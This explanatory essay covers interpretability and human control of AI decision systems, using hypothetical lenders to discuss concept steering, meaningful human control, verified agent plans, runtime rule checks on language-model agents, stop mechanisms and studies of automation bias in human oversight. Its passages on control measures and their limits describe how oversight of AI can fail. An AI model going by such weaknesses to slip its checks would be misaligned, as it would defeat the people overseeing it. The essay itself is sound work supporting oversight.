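Suppose the word "refuse" has a score of 2.0, of which 1.4 comes from "low income", 0.1 from "debt" and 0.5 from unnamed sources. If a developer removes the "low income" contribution, the score falls to 0.6, and the model may choose "grant" instead. Madsen and colleagues call such edits steering, and report that people can amplify or suppress a concept to correct the model's behaviour without retraining it.

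Nobody could label enough text by hand to train such a model, so the team wrote software that extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, reduced them to about 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens. The finished model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the team's experiments, the loss in performance did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. These are the developer's own measures, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

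The exact division covers only the last stage, so it shows how much "low income" contributed to "refuse" but not how the network decided that "low income" applied. If that concept responds partly to postcodes, the sum will still be exact but the explanation will mislead, as at Dogwood. Errors in the labelling software can also pass into the model.

### Smith's two conditions again

Smith required a representation to be readable as a statement of knowledge and to play a causal and essential role in the system's behaviour. The structures described in this section meet these conditions to different degrees.

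| Structure | Readable as a statement? | Takes part in the decision? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's loan rule | Yes | Yes | The credit committee |
| A chain of thought | Yes | Sometimes, and it is hard to tell when | The model |
| The "Texas" pattern | Only with special tools | Yes, as the intervention showed | Training |
| A Steerling concept | It has a readable name | Yes, at the last stage | Training on automatic labels |

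The last two rows are evidence against the claim that people must write the knowledge by hand. Nobody wrote a rule linking Dallas to Texas in Claude, yet researchers found something that worked like one and could change it. The rows are less clear evidence against the claim that the knowledge must be explicit. "Texas" and "low income" are closer to words than to statements, and a lender cannot work out the threshold of 30,000 from knowing that "low income" contributed 1.4. A researcher studying the patterns or a program tagging documents also had to supply the names.

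The word "essential" is also hard to apply to language models. Deleting Alder's rule stops the program from granting any loans, but a language model may reach the same answer by another route when researchers remove one pattern. An intervention that changes a decision shows that the pattern mattered in that case, but many such tests are needed to support a general statement about how the model treats low incomes.

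Elm also has a written rule, because its policy is in the prompt. It can test whether the rule affects the decision by changing the threshold from 30,000 to 27,000 and running the application again. If the model now grants the loan, the written threshold made a difference, whatever the chain of thought contains. But unlike Alder's inference engine, the model is not guaranteed to apply the policy to the next applicant.

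Young also describes Faithful CoT, a method that combines the two. The language model translates a question into a program in a formal language, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. Elm's model could write the loan rule as code and leave the decision to an inference engine. The code would meet both of Smith's conditions even though nobody wrote it by hand, and the trace from rule to refusal would be as faithful as Alder's. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that people cannot put into symbols. The translation can also go wrong, for instance by leaving out the condition about defaults, but an employee who knows the policy could spot the omission by reading one line.

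## Directing and stopping a system through explicit goals and rules

An employee who can read the loan rule in Elm's prompt can also edit it. This gives her control only if the model acts on the new version and she can foresee what the change will do. Philosophers and engineers have tried to state more generally when people control a system that acts without them. They use the term "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) notes that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

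### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account in 2018. It sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

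A system tracks a reason if it would act differently, and suitably, if that reason were absent. Similarly, a thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand lower on a colder day but would not move if only the humidity changed.

A readable rule can fail this test. If Alder set its threshold because people who earn less have too little left after rent, its rule does not track that reason when it refuses an applicant who earns 28,000 but owns her home and pays no rent. If the form records home ownership, Cedar's trained network may have learned to approve people like her, and would then track the committee's reason better than Alder's rule does.

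Tracking therefore does not require anyone to write the reason down. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Alder can show this more easily because anyone can see from its rule that home ownership makes no difference, whereas Cedar would have to run tests to find out.

Tracing can fail even when everybody involved is competent, because there may be nobody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits well but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Meeting both conditions for control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may still control it, and is to blame for that reason.

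### Whose reasons, and which kind?

A passenger may want her car to get her home before a football match starts, while legislators want it to stop at every stop sign. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons count, because the answer depends on the setting. Critics think this leaves engineers without a specification.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system should track normative reasons, the facts that actually favour an action. Engineers had mostly taken "reasons" to mean the user's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. But the theories of responsibility behind the framework concern a person's ability to respond to normative reasons. A drug addict has strong motives for what she does, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. Similarly, if a driver intends to drive on because she wrongly believes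 that a flooded road is open, a car that tracks only her intention will drive into the water.

This reading makes it harder to use tracking to identify who is responsible. Some writers hold a driver responsible to the extent that the car follows her reasons. But according to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons, so the reason to avoid a crash belongs to the designer as much as to the driver. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

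- Deny that people share all their reasons in this way.
- Go back to motivating reasons, and lose the support of the theories of responsibility.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he prefers.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons come with a role. For example, the head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students that a visiting journalist lacks, because she supervises them. They accept that this limits the framework to systems that act for someone with such a role. Veluwenkamp's solution seems simpler for a lender, which can use tracking to ask whether the program treats applicants as it should, and tracing to ask who is answerable if it doesn't.

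Even when people agree on which reasons matter, those reasons may not determine what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is a problem for both conditions of meaningful human control. Suppose one job candidate has more experience, another has better ideas, and neither is the better choice overall. A hiring system can pick either one without ignoring any relevant reason, but a manager who has to justify the choice cannot cite a reason that decided it.

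### Four properties to design for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to help engineers apply the two conditions. It discusses a self-driving car and a hiring system that scores video interviews as examples.

| Property | For the car | For the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which the system should operate, and limits that keep it there | The limits reflect safety and other road users' interests as well as road types | The employer considers applicants' control over how they present themselves |
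| Compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities | Driver and car do not each treat the other as in charge | Applicants, employer and system use the same meaning of "teamwork" |
| Ability and authority for the people who are responsible | The warning comes early enough for the driver to act | The manager assesses candidates herself before she signs off |
| Explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions | Investigators can find who approved the relevant design choice | The employer can identify who set the passing score |

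The third property implies that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but after an hour without driving she may not know what is around her, and blaming her if she then crashes makes her a scapegoat.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit links are more demanding than the original tracing condition. The links require a record of the human decisions behind the system, which provenance graphs can hold. The first property also needs explicit knowledge, and the paper suggests starting with an ontology of the environment and then studying which moral reasons apply there. But the moral limits will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and many relevant considerations are hard to measure. The people in charge therefore need the power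 to decide when the system may go beyond its limits, and to rule out its use altogether.

### An agent with beliefs, goals and plans

Some developers build human goals into the machine as explicit symbols. Calbimonte, Ciortea and colleagues point out in *Autonomy in the Age of Knowledge Graphs* that an agent cannot decide what to do from knowledge of what exists alone. It also needs procedural knowledge of how to achieve a task and normative knowledge of what others permit or require. For example, a traffic ontology can classify a van as a vehicle but contain no instructions for overtaking it.

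Belief-desire-intention agents, which researchers developed from the 1980s onwards, store procedural knowledge as plans. A "belief" is an entry in a database that the program treats as true, and an "intention" is a plan that the program has committed itself to. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a stopped car that blocks its lane. It has two plans for the goal of getting past:

- **Cross:** if the opposite lane is clear, signal, cross the centre line and return to the lane.
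- **Wait:** if the opposite lane is not clear, stay behind the stopped car.

The program then repeats a cycle:

1. Update the beliefs from the sensors.
2. Select a goal that needs attention.
3. Find the plans for that goal, and discard those whose conditions do not match the beliefs.
4. Commit to one of the remaining plans.
5. Carry out its next step, and start again.

To explain an action, the program prints the goal and the belief that led to the plan: "I crossed the line to get past the stopped car, because I believed that the opposite lane was clear." If someone asks why it had that goal, it can move up to the goal of reaching the destination, much as MYCIN moved up to a higher goal when a doctor typed WHY. Developers can also store such information for later. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) describes an ontology used to label a household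 robot's logs of raw sensor data with what the robot was doing and why.

The explanation is faithful even if the sensors missed an approaching lorry. In that case, it gives something like a motivating reason, while the lorry was a normative reason to stay in the lane. On Veluwenkamp's view, control requires the car to respond to the lorry, so accurately reporting the car's false belief is not enough.

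### Checking every run of the program

Because the plans are explicit, a model checker can examine them before the car goes on the road. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed one for agents of this kind. For the stopped car, the requirement might be:

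at every moment of every run: the car starts to cross the line → it believes that the opposite lane is clear

The checker lets each belief become true or false at any point, whatever the cause, rather than simulating a camera. Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight combinations at each step and about a billion sequences over ten steps. The checker can cover them all because many lead to the same program state, which it needs to examine only once.

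In this example, it would find that the program checks that the opposite lane is clear only when it commits to the plan, then signals before crossing. If a lorry appears while the car is signalling, the program's belief changes but the car crosses anyway. The developer can fix this fault by adding a second check immediately before the crossing. A road test might miss it for months, since it appears only when a vehicle arrives within those few seconds.

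In 2017 Maryam Kamali, Dennis, Fisher and others applied the method to vehicles that drive in a close convoy. Among other things, they verified that a vehicle does not start to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. They checked the timing with a separate tool.

Such proofs concern what the program does given its beliefs, so they cannot rule out a collision caused by a false belief. They still provide an important part of human control, because an engineer can prove that the car never deliberately chooses an action it believes is dangerous, and can then concentrate on testing its perception.

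### Ranking the rules of the road

A self-driving car's aim of getting past a stopped car can conflict with other aims, such as avoiding a lorry in the opposite lane or obeying a law against crossing the line. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy published a way to rank such aims, which they call a rulebook. Each rule gives a possible outcome a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance, and the designers put the rules in order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule with a higher priority.

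Here is a small rulebook with invented numbers. The opposite lane is clear, and the car predicts that the stopped vehicle will stay for 20 minutes.

| Rule, from highest to lowest priority | Wait | Squeeze past inside the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (speed of impact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1 metre from other vehicles (shortfall) | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Stay in the lane (distance over the line) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 m |
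| Do not delay the trip (minutes lost) | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting ranks best because it does better on the lane rule, which has priority over delay, the only rule on which crossing does better. The car would still wait even if the delay were 20 hours, because no delay can outweigh a higher-priority rule. Swapping the last two rules would get the car moving, but it would then also cut across the line on an empty bend to save a second.

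The designers could instead add a rule against waiting more than a minute behind a stationary vehicle, and rank it just above the lane rule. Waiting would then violate the new rule by 19 minutes, so the car crosses the line. In an ordinary queue, where it expects to move within a minute, it stays in its lane. The new rule, its priority and the predicted wait explain why the car crossed, although the prediction may come from a learned model that nobody can interpret.

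A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose the designers put the new rule above both the 1-metre gap and the lane, but do not rank those two against each other. Squeezing past and crossing are then both better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. This is a small instance of Kozlovski's problem, and the car needs some other way to choose. The designers can rank the two rules later, which settles this case without reversing any preference that the old order had established.

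The order itself is a moral and legal choice. A regulator can read and dispute it, and a company can attribute it to the people who approved it.

### Rules between a language model and its tools

A language-model agent has no such list of plans, but developers can check each action before it runs. Suppose Elm's model can now request documents, send letters and pay out loans. Elm could add this rule:

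- **Trigger:** the agent is about to pay out a loan.
- **Check:** the recorded income is below 30,000, or the credit report lists a default in the past 24 months.
- **Response:** block the payment and pass the file to a loan officer.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, is a language for writing rules in this form. A rule can stop the agent, ask a person, substitute another action or have the model reconsider. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so it still applies when the model generates a persuasive argument for breaking it.

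The researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run computer code and all hazardous actions by household robots. Self-driving cars complied with traffic law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds.

Those results depend on people writing suitable rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous household actions, though 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Its rules also identified 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Somebody has to check such rules for omissions, as with ontologies that a language model drafts.

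Harm can also build up from actions that are individually acceptable. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are her students, who tend to ask at short notice. Elm's agent might ask for extra documents mainly from applicants in one postcode. A rule that checks each request separately would allow them all. Elm could add a rule that counts requests by postcode, but someone would have to anticipate the pattern first.

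### Instructions in advance and adjustable autonomy

Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, and others do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for military systems of both kinds. It is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she wants if she can no longer decide.

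Devitt proposes a method in which commanders work with the system in simulations and exercises before deployment. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, and speed up an underwater drone that drifts for weeks, so that people can judge the decisions at a human pace. The commanders would then issue a directive authorising certain actions under stated conditions, and accept responsibility for those actions. Devitt does not specify the legal content, and she warns that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

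Baum and colleagues propose something similar for language-model agents, which they call a normative agenda. Elm's might contain:

- the purpose, such as deciding each application on the lender's policy;
- the limits of the agent's authority, such as never contacting an employer without the applicant's consent;
- wider considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as treating benefits and wages consistently;
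- the conditions for handing over to a person, such as two documents that give different incomes.

The manager reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda before the next round. The agenda's provisions are defaults with exceptions. For example, the professor's agent normally declines unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

Adjustable autonomy lets people change how much a running system decides on its own. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes a range from full human operation to full autonomy, in which a person can take over the whole system or only parts of it. Elm's agent could decide alone when an income is far from the threshold, recommend a decision when the income is between 28,000 and 32,000, and do no more than collect documents when the records conflict.

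Methnani and colleagues argue that human presence alone is not enough, since the person may lack the information or the means to influence what matters. To design for changes of control, developers must specify what the system may do, in which contexts, and what the operator knows. This does not ensure that the operator will be ready when the system hands over control, which has to be tested in experiments.

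### When the rules fail

Programmers cannot fully predict the situations that a robot will meet. Liu and Xu note that when a situation falls outside the rules, the system has to rely on human judgement. The designers must therefore decide how the system treats actions that no rule mentions. If it forbids them, it will often stop and ask. If it allows them, it can do things that the designers would have forbidden had they foreseen them. Longer lists of rules help, but Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could complete one, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another.

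**Two rules conflict.** Suppose Elm's agent must send every decision within 30 days and must not send a refusal until an officer has reviewed it. On day 30, a refusal is awaiting review and no officer is available. Without a priority between the rules, the agent may stall or follow whichever rule the software checks first. A model checker can search for situations in which every available action, including doing nothing, breaks a rule, but it cannot determine which rule should take priority.

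**A term is vague.** "Keep a safe distance" is clear enough for a driving instructor but not for a program. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the car technology company Mobileye defined the smallest safe gap behind another car as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at w. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 40 metres when b is 4 m/s² and 22 metres when b is 6 m/s². The formula defines "safe" precisely, but somebody has to choose b, and a value that suits a dry road may be dangerous on ice.

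**Stopping partway through a task can be unsafe.** A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the accident that the command was meant to prevent. Pilots continue a take-off if an engine fails beyond a certain speed, because too little runway remains to stop. Similarly, if Elm's agent stops after paying out a loan but before recording the debt, the accounts will be wrong. Designers therefore have to define a fallback for each stage of a task, such as pulling over, completing the take-off or reversing the payment. To choose the right fallback, the system has to represent which stage it has reached, so even stopping may depend on some explicit knowledge.

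### Control that needs no reasons

Cutting the power to Cedar's server stops its network whether or not anyone understands how the network works. Other limits work from outside the system too. A lender can cap the total that an agent may pay out in a day, and a manufacturer can keep a drone within a boundary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a city can keep self-driving cars away from cyclists by giving each their own lanes.

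| Form of control | What people or the system must represent |
|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Nothing about the system's reasons |
| A spending cap or a boundary | One limit on its actions |
| Taking over part of the task | The current situation, in terms the operator understands |
| Blocking particular actions | The actions and the conditions that rule them out |
| Changing its goals or priorities | The goals and priorities themselves, in a form that affects what it does |

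An off switch is more reliable if it bypasses the program it stops, as a separate circuit does. In a belief-desire-intention agent, a stop message that arrives as another goal takes effect only if the program selects it, and a faulty program may never do so.

A person who can stop a system still has to know when to stop it. Veluwenkamp points out that someone who can pause a system but cannot judge its recommendations may not know enough to be responsible for letting it continue. However, she does not always need to know the system's reasons to decide when to stop it. For example, a passenger can see that a car is drifting towards a wall, and a manager can see that refusals have doubled since Monday.

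Switching off Cedar's network prevents further wrongful refusals but does not get the applicant her loan. Somebody still has to decide her case again or change how the system treats people like her. Alder can add an exception for people who own their homes. Cedar can retrain its network on different examples, but must then test the new version to find out what else has changed.

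## Whether explanations help people oversee a system

Explanations are supposed to help people know when to stop or overrule a system. Suppose Cedar, whose trained network decides on loans, has an officer review every refusal before the letter goes out. A clerk has typed an income of 28,000 instead of 82,000. The officer has to notice that the figure differs from the payslip, judge that this makes the refusal wrong, and reverse it before the letter is sent. An explanation that cites low income would accurately report why the network refused the loan, but it would make the wrong refusal look reasonable.

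*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an overseer can succeed, each more demanding than the last. She can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it so well that the two perform better together than either does alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says she needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Of these, an explanation mainly helps with knowledge.

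### Automation bias and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow advice that other evidence contradicts. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues observed both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid.

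The habit is partly reasonable. If Cedar's network is right 98% of the time, an officer who reviews 50 files a day and agrees with every decision will make about one mistake a day and finish sooner.

Language models can mislead trained professionals too. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received advice without errors. The trial had no group without a model, so it does not show how many of their mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

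People who oversee an automated system can also lose the skills that oversight requires. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while depriving them of everyday practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible example in 2025. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to detect the growths. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain the drop.

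### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors measured only whether explanations made advice more acceptable. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes more easily when they could see how it worked.

They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Some saw the formula and others only the prediction. The simplest version was

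price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could account for differences between the groups.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula greatly overestimated its price because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not.

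A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants received a warning about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the price, as before. The warning essentially eliminated that disadvantage and improved people's corrections overall.

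Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange apartment because the formula gave them too much to look at. This counts against the expectation that readable knowledge brings control, since a formula with two inputs is about as readable as a model can be. But the researchers chose the strange apartments by reading the formula and working out where it would fail. A readable model may therefore help someone who studies it in advance more than someone who judges cases one after another. That would be a reason for Alder, whose written rule decides every case, to have its credit committee examine the rule before its officers start using it.

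The participants were members of the public estimating prices with one kind of model. An experienced valuer might have noticed the third bathroom regardless of what else was on the screen.

### When the person is as good as the machine

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies usually performed much better than the people. Anything that persuades people to agree with a better decision-maker will improve their accuracy, even if they don't understand its decisions. In one study on predicting loan defaults, people with AI help closed only about two-thirds of the gap between their own performance and the AI's, so the lender would have done better using the AI alone.

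Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words chosen by LIME.

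People working alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews. They were right on 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than people or the AI alone, and on 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

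People can also be wrong about what helps them. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by a person rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. These participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A loan officer doesn't find out whether the people she refuses would have repaid, so she has less chance to learn when the network is unreliable.

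### From 106 experiments to 420 papers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results of a system of AI agents that the researchers later built to find and analyse new studies of generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive value in the table means that people working with AI did better than the comparison.

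| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of adding an explanation | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |

The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results, because few studies of generative AI also measured the AI working alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. Still, the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, and both show that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

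The gain in the last row is relative to people working alone, so it doesn't establish that explanations help people oversee an AI. Explanations could produce this gain simply by making people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat the result as exploratory. Studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. AI agents extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

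In the 2024 analysis, whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One group of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about it. If so, an overseer's competence may matter more than the explanation she reads, and the decline in the Polish doctors' detection rate is more worrying.

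### Rules, contrasts and evidence to check

A poor result for highlighted words may not apply to other kinds of explanation. Bansal's team tried highlighting the words that favoured each of the two possible verdicts, either in every case or only when the AI was unsure. The second method made people less inclined to follow an uncertain AI, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. A person who suspects that the AI is wrong must still find the right answer themselves.

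Other experiments have compared different forms of explanation, with mixed results:

- **Rules.** Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples from similar cases in 2021, using advice on managing diabetes. Rules helped people understand the system slightly better. Both forms seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice, and neither improved their decisions.
- **Contrasts.** Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared feature attributions with counterfactuals, which describe a change that would reverse the prediction, also in 2021. On a task people knew something about, attributions met more of their criteria for a useful explanation. More recently, Zana Buçinca and colleagues explained how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved their own later decisions more than ordinary explanations did.
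- **Evidence.** Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims in 2023. People worked faster with a language model's explanations than with retrieved passages, and about as accurately, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Arguments for both sides reduced the problem without doing significantly better than the passages.

In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions using a language model. They also found that explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

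Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer. Their claim fits these results fairly well, and it also fits the loan case. A SHAP score for income and a trace of Alder's rule would both point the officer to the figure of 28,000, but she would find the typing error only by checking the payslip. A provenance record that links the figure to the payslip might therefore help her more than either.

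That remains a guess, because none of these experiments compares a rule trace, a SHAP score and a link to the source document on the same decisions, some of them known to be wrong. The two meta-analyses record whether people received an explanation, but they do not compare different forms of explanation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that most research on people working with AI consists of short laboratory studies, often about collaboration in general rather than oversight. An officer in her third month of reviewing refusals may pay attention very differently from a volunteer in the first fifteen minutes.

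### Drivers who feel in control

A person overseeing a car may have a second or two to act, with no time to read anything. George, Suryana and colleagues (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, driver and automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation gave way once the driver pushed hard enough. Each driver did four trials in each mode and rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" after every trial.

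Drivers reacted faster and felt more in control in the shared mode. Across the trials, however, a stronger feeling of control went with slower reactions, contrary to what the researchers expected. Drivers who felt in control might have become complacent, although the faster reactions in the shared mode count against that explanation. Alternatively, drivers who reacted late may have had to turn the wheel further, which made them feel more in control.

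The drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering clashed less with theirs, although it followed a fixed path and understood nothing about them. The researchers predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and confirmed only this one. The study had 24 young participants, mostly from one university, so it might have missed others.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, studied real driving using interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" test software. They searched the transcripts for moments when a driver described both what the car did and how it felt. Drivers reported feeling safe in 54 of these, and in 13 of the 54 the car had not done what they wanted or expected. One driver who felt safe kept a foot over the pedal so that he could override sudden braking. Another who felt safe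 thought the car was the better driver, and was not obviously ready to intervene.

Neither study tested explanations, but they show why a lender should not judge its review process by asking officers whether they feel in control of the network.

### Green's case against oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to make human oversight possible, and many public bodies rely on similar duties. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff.

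Cedar could easily exploit this by having one officer confirm several hundred refusals a day and announcing that a person makes every decision. If a wrongful refusal came to light, the audit trail would correctly show that she had approved it, but it would also draw attention away from the managers who set her workload.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Green's. Bansal's participants and the AI did better together than either did alone, and the 2024 analysis found the same for people who were better than the AI on their own. Some people can therefore oversee some systems, but a policy that only requires a person to be present does not establish that the particular person can oversee the particular system.

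### Making the overseer's job possible

Green's critics might call for better oversight, and the usual suggestion is training. Training probably helps, but the doctors in Qazi's trial had completed an AI course and still did worse when the model's output misled them. An officer who is reminded to be careful still doesn't know which of her 50 files is wrong.

Workload and authority are harder to fix with training. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can erode overseers' motivation and attention. An officer who needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal, but not to confirm it, also has an incentive to confirm it. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad designs give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They propose several layers of oversight, in which officers correct individual decisions, developers look for problems across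 many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. Developers could discover, for example, that refusals had risen in one postcode, which an officer could hardly see from single files.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. He does not propose to abolish human review or ban algorithms. The process would be slow, and a private lender has no electorate to approve its software, but a regulator could demand the same evidence from the lender.

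*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to test human oversight. One is a checklist, which can confirm that an overseer has been trained and has a stop button. The other is an experiment, which takes time and expertise but can measure whether she finds the system's errors and overrides them correctly.

Suppose Cedar gives an officer 1,000 refusals, 20 of which it knows to be wrong. She reverses 12 of the 20, but also 30 of the 980 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 38. Cedar might still want her to review refusals, because wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one do different kinds of harm. It could then repeat the test with other officers, giving some of them SHAP scores and others the applicants' payslips.
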